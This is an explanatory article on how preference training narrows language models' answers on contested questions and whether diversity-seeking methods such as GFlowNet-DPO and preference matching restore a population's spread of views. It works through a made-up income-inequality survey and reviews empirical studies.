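# Whether training language models for diverse answers represents a wider range of human values

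## How preference training works and what it could mean to represent values

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust its answers to fit what people say they prefer. It gives a chatbot much of its tone and helpfulness. On questions where people disagree, it also affects which opinions users read, because the standard methods push the model toward the answers that raters score highest. Diversity-seeking alignment methods instead train a model to sample many good answers, and their developers argue that the resulting model represents more people.

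*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, where 55 percent of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20 percent wider access to education and job training, 15 percent a universal basic income, and 10 percent lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. If a language model named a higher minimum wage 99 percent of the time, it would be giving the most popular answer, but hardly anyone who asked would read about the proposals the other 45 percent prefer.

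A better model could describe all four proposals in one answer, or argue for whichever proposal a user asks about. Or it could name each proposal as often as the public does, so that about one user in seven reads about a basic income. A model that does one of these may fail at the others, and the differences start with how a model produces an answer.

### An answer is a draw from a distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy is the resulting probability distribution over answers to a given prompt.

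Suppose 1,000 people separately ask a model the inequality question. If the policy gives the minimum wage answer with 99 percent probability, about 990 of them read that answer. If the policy follows the survey, about 550 read it and about 100 read the case for lower taxes. Nobody can tell from a single answer which policy produced it, so any representation that sampling provides exists only across many conversations.

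### From raters' choices to a trained policy

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text from the internet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists three kinds of training that developers use next: instruction fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where software can check the result. Software can't check which proposal best reduces inequality, so preference training probably affects answers to questions like that more than training on checkable tasks does.

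*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. This step produces the reference model, which is the model before preference training.

Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a rater says which are better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each pair with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

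Developers then fit a reward model, a model that scores answers, to these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that returns a single number. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

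P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) turns this into 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))], so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that a rater prefers A, a one-point lead for A means 73 percent, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. The formula can also be used to estimate score differences from raters' choices. If 80 percent of raters prefer the minimum-wage answer to the basic-income answer, the best-fitting scores differ by the natural logarithm of 80/20, which is about 1.39.

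Training penalizes the reward model for giving a low probability to the answer that the rater chose. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

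Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation that often works well. *Lecture 8* in the course notes for his book is more critical of the broader idea of a single score. It cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. Raters' preferences mostly break these axioms. They drift during the work, depend on framing, can be circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. These problems arise even with one rater, before anyone pools the choices of 40.

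In the last step the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward those with high scores. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and train the policy to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

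The KL term compares each answer's probability under the new policy with its probability under the reference model. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over answers drawn from the new policy, and it is zero if nothing has changed. β (beta) sets the term's strength, and Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1.

Suppose a reference model follows the survey shares exactly, and a trained policy gives the minimum wage 99 percent and splits the rest evenly. The KL term is then about 0.54. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts only about 0.05 from the average reward, far less than the 1.39-point gap in the example above, which may help explain why less popular answers can vanish. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) nonetheless say in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy close to the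 kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the same term.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model by using a formula that links each reward function to the policy that maximizes it under the KL penalty. Developers replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy and fit it directly to the raters' choices, which in theory leads to the same best policy as training with a separate reward model. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative for models with public weights. The same review describes Constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. This method needs fewer human comparisons and shifts some influence from raters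 to whoever writes the principles.

### Measuring and adjusting variety

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over answers. It is the sum of each answer's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed, and is measured in bits. A policy that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero, and one that gives four answers with equal probability has an entropy of two bits. The survey shares have an entropy of 1.68 bits, compared with about 0.10 bits for the policy that names the minimum wage 99 percent of the time.

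Sampling temperature is a setting that anyone running the model can change after training. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

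Raising the temperature partly fixes a model's repetition when answers are one token long. If the four proposals are options A to D, a temperature of 2 lowers the 99 percent to about 85 and raises the others to about 5 percent each. But temperature only rescales the probabilities that training leaves. Three options with equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature, so no setting will recover the survey's 20, 15 and 10 percent. In longer answers, the flattening applies at every token, so unlikely tokens accumulate. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At the normal temperature, "Dr. Amelia" kept appearing. At 1.4, the stories varied more, but some broke down into strings of non-words.

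### Three meanings of "represent"

A model that gives varied answers does not necessarily represent the range of human values. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions of what it calls pluralism in a model, and researchers still use them.

Overton pluralism means presenting all reasonable answers, often within one response. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. On the inequality question, such a model would describe all four proposals to every user. But someone has to decide what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it, and people could argue about whether 10 percent is a significant swath. A plain list also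 doesn't distinguish a majority view from a marginal one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

With steerable pluralism, a model faithfully answers from a requested perspective. A user who asks how a supporter of a basic income would reduce inequality gets that supporter's reasoning, and another user can ask for the case for tax cuts. This is difficult to do faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model may react strongly to a group's name while relying on a stereotype of its members. Steering also depends on the user asking for it. Someone who asks the question without requesting a perspective gets the default answer, which may still be the minimum wage 99 times in 100.

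A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as the reference population would. The reference population is the people whose preferences the model should match, and their shares of answers form the target distribution. Here that means 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent, with one proposal per response. Sorensen and colleagues see a use for this wherever a model stands in for a population, for instance to pilot a survey. They also warn that the model will often give a harmful opinion if that opinion is common, and that for many open-ended questions nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

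Questions of fact need different treatment. Rafailov and colleagues observe that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. The case for matching answers to the share of people who hold each view is strongest where no answer is plainly correct. The inequality question is a mixed case because economists can test some of the claimed effects of each proposal.

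The definitions can conflict. A model that lists all four proposals every time gives an answer few survey respondents would give. In the lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) reported that current training after pretraining increases Overton pluralism and often reduces distributional pluralism. So a critic who says preference training narrows the range of opinion and a developer who says it broadens that range may both be right, because they are describing different properties.

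### The claim and its parts

Slocum and colleagues claim that their diversity-seeking method lets a model represent a wider range of society's viewpoints and, at the right setting, match the share of the population that holds each one. This is mainly a claim about distributional pluralism, and it raises three separate questions.

Researchers can determine whether sampling makes answers more varied without asking anyone's opinion. They draw many answers to one prompt and measure how much the answers differ.

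Counting different answers isn't enough to tell whether their variety matches people's values. Sorensen mentions in the lecture that models asked for a random number almost always pick 7. Fixing this would add variety without representing anyone's values. Even when the answers express opinions, their variety can fail to match what people believe, as four possible policies for the survey question show. The last column gives the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the survey.

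| Policy | Minimum wage | Education and training | Basic income | Lower taxes | Entropy (bits) | Answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the survey | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 1.68 | 0% |
| Nearly always the leader | 99% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.10 | 44% |
| All equally often | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 | 30% |
| Survey shares reversed | 10% | 15% | 20% | 55% | 1.68 | 50% |

The reversed policy has exactly the same entropy as the survey, but it matches the survey less closely than the policy that nearly always gives the leading answer. The most varied policy still misplaces 30 percent of its answers. Wu and Bodhwani add that a concentrated policy may be entirely appropriate where a population strongly agrees.

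Someone has to decide which people the model should match. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that a project manager or client often decides which values raters should prioritize. The imaginary survey doesn't specify its respondents. A poll in another country, or among the model's own users, could produce different shares, and a model that matched one of these groups exactly would then misrepresent the other.

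## Why maximizing reward suppresses minority answers

Suppose a developer has settled whose preferences count, and 51 percent of those people prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model turns that split into a reward difference of ln(51/49), or about 0.04. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show what happens if training maximizes only the average reward. A policy that gives A with probability p earns an average reward of r(B) + 0.04p, where r(B) is the reward for B. This rises with p, so the best policy gives A every time.

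A 51 percent majority and a 99 percent majority lead to the same policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this kind of collapse already follows from the goal of maximizing expected reward, so the common explanations, a weak penalty or a training process that tries too few alternatives, are incomplete.

### What the KL penalty changes

In practice developers usually add the KL penalty, and the best policy then has an exact formula. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. Training maximizes

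Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition, the quantity to maximize becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Training can't change Z. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this formula. The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training reaches the optimum.

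Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

If 80 percent of raters prefer the minimum-wage answer to the basic-income answer, the two scores differ by ln 4. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the first factor is 1. With β at 0.1, the second factor is exp(10 × ln 4) = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. The trained model would therefore give the basic-income answer to about one user in a million, even though one rater in five prefers it.

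According to Slocum and colleagues, if the reference model gives every answer equal probability, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its share of raters raised to the power 1/β. At the usual values of β, that power is between 10 and 100. The table gives the resulting probability of answer A.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
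| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split, and the remedies that both Xiao and Slocum propose start from this result. At β = 0.1, the minority answer keeps a substantial share only if the raters are almost evenly split. If the scores fit all four shares in the inequality survey, the best policy at 0.1 names education and training about once in 25,000 answers and lower taxes about once in 25 million. That policy suppresses minority answers much more than the one that names the minimum wage 99 percent of the time.

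Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the KL penalty, which combines a penalty on answers that are unlikely under the reference model with a bonus for entropy. Because β sets the strength of both, a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from the reference model also lowers the bonus for variety. Removing the KL penalty altogether would make the collapse worse, as the 51 to 49 example shows. The penalty limits the collapse, but at the usual settings it is too weak to preserve most minority answers.

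Developers often stop training before it reaches the optimum, so real policies may be less extreme than those in the table. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but say it can't remove it because the training target is still skewed.

### Answers that the reference model rarely gives

The formula also weights each answer by the probability the reference model gave it. Suppose raters are evenly divided between the minimum wage and a basic income, but the reference model names the minimum wage 99 times in 100. Both answers earn the same score, so the exponential factor is 1 and the trained policy keeps the 99 to 1 ratio, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that how varied the best policy's answers are depends mainly on the penalty's strength and on how reward differences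 compare with the reference probabilities. They note that when two good answers earn the same reward, weakening the penalty does not make the rarer one more likely.

At β = 0.1, the basic-income answer would need a score lead of 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46, to become as likely as the other answer. That lead corresponds to 61 percent of raters preferring it. At β = 1, it would need 99 percent of them. A developer therefore has to choose between a low β, which exaggerates the raters' majority, and a high β, which preserves whatever imbalance the reference model had.

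If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the trained model will never produce it, however many raters would prefer it, because training multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this bias, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences.

They argue that better ratings would not solve the problem. Even if the reward model's scores captured the population's preferences exactly, with no errors from scarce data or from fitting conflicting opinions into one number, the best policy would still multiply the scores' effect by the reference probabilities. At any β below 1, it would also exaggerate the differences between preferences.

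*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the best policy, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is sound, but it holds even if an answer's probability is one in a million. Although language models give every token at least a tiny probability, sampling can reduce it to zero. A common setting called top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. If that total is 90 percent and each proposal is a single token, a model that matched the survey perfectly would never name lower taxes, because the other three proposals already add up to 90 percent.

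Xiao and colleagues measured how unevenly two small reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, divide probability between two answers to the same prompt. The first answer's share was very often close to zero or one, while the reward models' preferences between the same answers were spread much more evenly. Differences in length may explain part of this, since a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one.

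This is good evidence about individual texts but weaker evidence about opinions. A model can produce thousands of different texts in favor of a basic income, and the probability that it expresses that opinion is the sum of their probabilities, so the opinion could remain common even if each wording were rare.

### How much narrowing researchers have measured

Early measurements pointed in the direction the theory predicts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) summarizes a finding by Kirk and colleagues (2023) that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety among answers to one prompt and across different prompts. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment on multiple-choice survey questions, and the models' answers before alignment were mostly closer to the spread of human answers. Developers have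 since replaced the models in both studies.

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to separate the effect of preference training from that of other fine-tuning by comparing five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one with preference training and one without. In one test, each model simulated 150 people and named the color each person associated with each of 199 words, twice per person. The score was how much more the answers differed between people than between one person's two answers. Human participants scored 15.82, higher than any model. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average.

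A second test asked which of two animals, or which of two politicians, was more similar to a third. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of the same word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' probability by about 0.08, though some model pairs showed no loss and the Gemma models showed an increase at some temperature settings. In four of the five model pairs, the training used AI feedback rather than human ratings. Word colors differ greatly from political values, but the comparison with real people is valuable because many studies of narrowing don't include one.

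*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent study, drew 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions taken from real chatbot conversations, and reported detailed results for 25 models. It measured the similarity of pairs of answers by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and question, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

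Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that those low scores are a poor benchmark, because two answers to one question share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. They reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs with different ideas typically scored about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

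The same researchers asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. A sculptor came second at 18.4 percent, partly because some answers listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1 percent used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus, so nobody knows how much of this concentration is excessive without human answers for comparison. Neither study compared models before and after preference training, so they show that current models repeat themselves but not why.

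Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the cause on questions of value. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one side of each of six such differences. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the chosen answers, the copies picked the trained side on nearly all new questions well before they had seen all the training data once. They did so even on questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. Reinforcement learning and DPO also moved the models toward the trained side.

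The researchers also told the models outright to answer from the opposing side. The models complied at first, but less and less as training went on, and a weaker KL penalty made this decline worse. In most failures, the model also could not identify which of the two options expressed the opposing view. Briefly training Llama-3.1 to identify it raised compliance on new questions from near zero to over 90 percent, and the model largely kept its trained default. So the opposing view was recoverable, but without this extra training, a user who asked for it would not have got it.

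In this experiment, models became less able to give other perspectives on request as their default answers narrowed. This weakens the usual defense of a narrow default, which relies on steerable pluralism and assumes that users can always ask for another perspective. The experiment was more extreme than ordinary training because the data in most runs treated one side's preference as everyone's. The loss may be smaller in a commercial model, which learns from many kinds of feedback at once.

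### Lost perspectives or longer answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offer a more favorable reading of the drop in variety. They compared Llama 2, which was only pretrained, with its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 broader questions from online forums. Like others, they found that the aligned model's answers were more alike. On the contested questions, the average word overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36. But the aligned model's answers were also about eleven times as long.

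A long answer can contain the content of several short ones. To test this, the researchers drew five answers from the pretrained model for each answer from the aligned one. GPT-4 rated how helpful each pretrained answer was and how much of its content the aligned answer covered. The aligned answers tended to cover the helpful content, and what they left out came mostly from unhelpful answers, such as stray code or off-topic text.

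The researchers also sorted answers to the contested questions by the position they took. The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no. The aligned model presented both sides much more often, and it did so consistently from one sample to the next. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment reduces distributional pluralism and increases Overton pluralism.

The finding undercuts the claim that less variety between answers must mean fewer perspectives for the reader. On the inequality question, a user who reads a fair account of all four proposals loses nothing if the next user reads the same account. It is less clear how far this generalizes. An answer to a yes-or-no question is complete if it covers both sides, but a model can more easily leave out positions when a question has four or ten serious ones. GPT-4 had also gone through preference training, and it may have rated the missing content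 unhelpful partly because it had learned preferences similar to the aligned model's. Many requests also call for a single recommendation, slogan or story, and the answers to those will not survey the options.

For tasks where software can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety was real narrowing and how much was the removal of mistakes. They did this by measuring how much variety disappeared among correct answers alone. Real narrowing accounted for 83 percent of the loss in a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and less than 10 percent in one of two programming tests. They conclude that both sides of the dispute are right, in proportions that depend on the task. The same calculation isn't possible for opinions, because there is no set of correct answers to filter by.

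### Penalty, data or optimizer

Studies of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks mostly find that removing the KL penalty does not preserve more variety, which suggests that the penalty is not the main cause of the loss. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), variety kept falling without the penalty, while including it preserved some of the original model's variety but lowered training accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests of a small model at penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.3. At 0.3, the model's diversity score on a meal-planning task was 0.93 after training, close to its initial 0.91. On a mathematical task, the same setting limited learning so much that the model solved only 21 percent of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82 percent for a method that replayed earlier solutions.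 Both results fit the formula, since a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, which is useful only if the original model was already varied and good.

A different penalty might preserve more minority answers. The standard one averages over the new policy's answers, so it barely penalizes a policy for dropping an answer that the reference model gives. The reversed version, called forward KL, averages over the reference model's answers and penalizes such omissions heavily. In experiments on reasoning problems, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the standard version left a model with one style of solution and the forward version produced several. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that this holds generally, because in their analysis both versions tend to favor a single kind of answer when the penalty is weak. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another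 measure from the same mathematical family leaves the reference model's bias in place.

Training data can also narrow a model's answers before preference training begins. Karouzos and colleagues traced this in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models learned to imitate reasoning examples written by just two other models. This stage removed 62 percent of the pretrained model's variety, and DPO removed only another 4 percentage points. A second line, which imitated a broader mix of sources, lost 38 percent at this stage and another 23 points during DPO. The first line ended up with 34 percent of the original variety and the second with 38 percent.

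| Olmo 3 line | Change from imitation | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teacher models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Broader sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Broader data delayed the loss but had little effect on its final size. The comparison is imperfect because the second line started from the first line's model after imitation and regained part of what that model had lost. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the loss to preference training alone. Imitation produces the reference model, so an answer that disappears at that stage starts preference training with almost no probability, and the formula preserves that disadvantage.

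On prompts about contested topics, the model line with two teachers lost 78 percent of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can't show whether any perspectives went missing, or which ones. Some of that line's answers still contradicted one another even though their wording had become more similar.

A third line of Olmo models skipped imitation and DPO and used only reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty. It kept 93 percent of the original variety, but this apparent counterexample is limited because five of the six models were rewarded only for mathematics, code or following instructions, which probably did little to favor one opinion over another. All six were also much less capable, solving 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for the line with two teachers.

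The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training, can affect how fast variety disappears and how far a run gets before it stops. GX-Chen and colleagues argue against trying to prevent this loss of variety by changing the optimizer, because a concentrated policy is the correct solution to the problem that developers set. A better optimizer would only come closer to that solution. Their method changes the rewards so that the best policy gives every good answer a similar probability.

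## Training a model to sample in proportion to reward

If the policy that maximizes average reward is concentrated on a few answers, developers can change the training objective. They can specify how often each answer should appear and train the model to match those frequencies. In reward-proportional sampling, the model produces each answer with a probability proportional to some positive function of its reward.

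Sampling "in proportion to reward," in the broad sense, can preserve a minority preference or nearly erase it, depending on the function applied to the reward. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, so the function is usually an exponential. In the case where 80 percent of raters prefer the minimum-wage answer to the basic-income answer, sampling in proportion to exp(r) reproduces the raters' 4 to 1 split, while sampling in proportion to exp(10r) produces the same million-to-one ratio as standard training.

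*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) shows how sampling in proportion to reward differs from maximizing it, using a task that involves no opinions. The researchers asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random whole number between 0 and 100, and its answers heavily favored some numbers. Training it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes reward, mostly eliminated invalid answers but left the valid ones very uneven, because they all earned the same reward and shifting probability between them would not increase it. The model's KL divergence from a perfectly even distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001 when the researchers trained it to match equal probabilities directly.

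### Flows through a tree of partial answers

Hu and colleagues did this training with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that dates from 2021. It treats writing an answer as following a path through a tree that branches at every token. Flow enters the tree at the blank page and divides at each branch, like water, and the amount that reaches each complete answer has to equal that answer's reward.

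Suppose the model words the four proposals as "Raise the minimum wage" (with a reward of 55), "Raise education spending" (20), "Introduce a basic income" (15) and "Introduce tax cuts" (10). Of the 100 units that enter the tree, 75 pass through "Raise" and 25 through "Introduce", so the model should begin with "Raise" 75 percent of the time. After "Raise", it should continue with "the minimum wage" 55 times in 75, or about 73 percent of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 55 percent, the correct share for the whole answer, even though the model chooses only one piece at a time.

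Real answers have far too many possible continuations for anyone to add up their rewards. GFlowNet training therefore checks that neighboring flows are consistent, a condition called detailed balance. Write s for a partial answer, s′ for the same text with one more token, and F for the flow through each. Since a piece of text has only one predecessor, the condition is

F(s) × π(next token | s) = F(s′)

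The flows themselves are still unknown. But a language model can stop at almost any point, and the flow that leaves the tree when it stops has to equal the reward for stopping there. So F(s) is the reward r(s) divided by the probability of stopping at s. Substituting this for both flows leaves only rewards and the model's own probabilities:

r(s) × π(next token | s) × π(stop | s′) = r(s′) × π(stop | s)

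For each token of an answer, training takes the logarithm of the left side divided by the right and squares it. The loss is the sum of these squares. If it were zero for every possible answer, the model would sample complete answers exactly in proportion to their rewards.

Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) applied this idea to preference training in *GDPO*. Their method, GFlowNet-DPO, learns directly from pairs of answers, as DPO does. Much of the reward comes from the reference model. Tokens that model was more likely to write receive a higher reward, and an additional term rewards stopping where it would probably stop. This keeps the text fluent and prevents answers from ending abruptly. At the end of each answer, the method adds a term for the probability that people prefer it to the other answer in the pair.

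Kwon and colleagues set that probability to 1 for the winner of each pair and 0 for the loser, and they note that DPO makes a similar assumption. A pair on which 51 percent of raters would agree therefore gets the same label as one on which 99 percent would. Because the reward doesn't contain the share of raters who agreed, sampling in proportion to the reward can't be expected to reproduce that share. This is a serious gap if the aim is distributional pluralism, but it matters less if the aim is only more varied text.

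### What GFlowNet-DPO gained and lost

Kwon and colleagues trained two small OPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on about 170,000 pairs of chatbot answers and 90,000 pairs of summaries. They measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of two answers. They measured quality by win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer from the dataset. These are the results for the chatbot task.

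| Method and sampling temperature | Diversity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1.0 | 35.3 | 51.8% |
| DPO, 1.2 | 42.8 | 46.7% |
| DPO, 1.5 | 50.8 | 20.6% |
| GFlowNet-DPO, 1.0 | 69.0 | 43.7% |

GFlowNet-DPO's answers were nearly twice as diverse as DPO's but won 8 percentage points fewer comparisons. The size of this gap in quality is uncertain because the standard error of GFlowNet-DPO's win rate was about 9 points, compared with 2 for DPO. Raising DPO's temperature was clearly a worse way to get variety. At a temperature of 1.5, DPO's answers were still less diverse than GFlowNet-DPO's and won only about a fifth of the comparisons. GFlowNet-DPO did worse against the other methods on summaries, where there is less room for legitimate variety.

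DPO is a low baseline for diversity. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, with no preference training afterward, scored 54.6. GFlowNet-DPO scored about 14 points higher than that, so it did more than avoid DPO's loss of variety. Most of this lead disappeared at lower temperatures. At 0.8, GFlowNet-DPO scored 50.0 and the fine-tuned model scored 47.2, and at 0.6 they scored 42.4 and 40.4. Lowering the temperature mainly removes unlikely tokens, so much of the extra variety may have come from those tokens. Length doesn't seem to explain the extra variety, since GFlowNet-DPO's answers averaged 69 tokens and DPO's averaged 176.

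The published samples give some idea of what the score measures. In one conversation, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. One GFlowNet-DPO answer declines to give medical advice, another asks for more details about the user's situation, and a third offers information about long-term consequences. The answers handle the conversation differently, but all three are compatible with the same view of drinking.

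Kwon and colleagues warn in their introduction that a lack of diversity may under-represent some demographic groups, and in their conclusion they describe greater diversity as crucial for representing more of them. They didn't test this claim, because they never compared the answers with any group's preferences, and they list the relationship between diversity and alignment as an open question.

### Replacing the KL penalty with entropy

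Xiao and colleagues started from the frequencies they wanted and worked backward to a training objective. They call a policy "preference matching" if it gives each answer the probability

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where the sum covers all possible answers. They then looked for a term R, depending on an answer's probability, that makes this the best policy when training maximizes the average of r(y) + R(π(y)).

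At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) to be the same for every answer. In a preference-matching policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant, so the requirement becomes

R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

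R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants make no difference because each adds the same amount to the total for every policy. That leaves −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy, measured here with natural logarithms. So the entropy term must have a weight of exactly one. The KL penalty doesn't have this form. In the 80 to 20 case, the new objective gives an 80 to 20 split whatever the reference model's split was.

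This objective is equivalent to a KL penalty with β at 1 and a reference model that gives every possible text the same probability. The vast majority of possible texts are nonsense. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ texts of four tokens. If the reward model scored each nonsense text 20 points below a good answer, each would be about half a billion times less likely than the good answer, but together they would appear in samples about 13 billion times as often.

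In the experiments, the plain version failed to produce natural text. On OPT-1.3B, its perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. The gap was much smaller on Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48.

Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a conditional version. It uses the entropy term for answers whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and an ordinary KL penalty with β at 1 for answers below it. They prove that the best policy still matches the reward model's preferences among the answers above the threshold.

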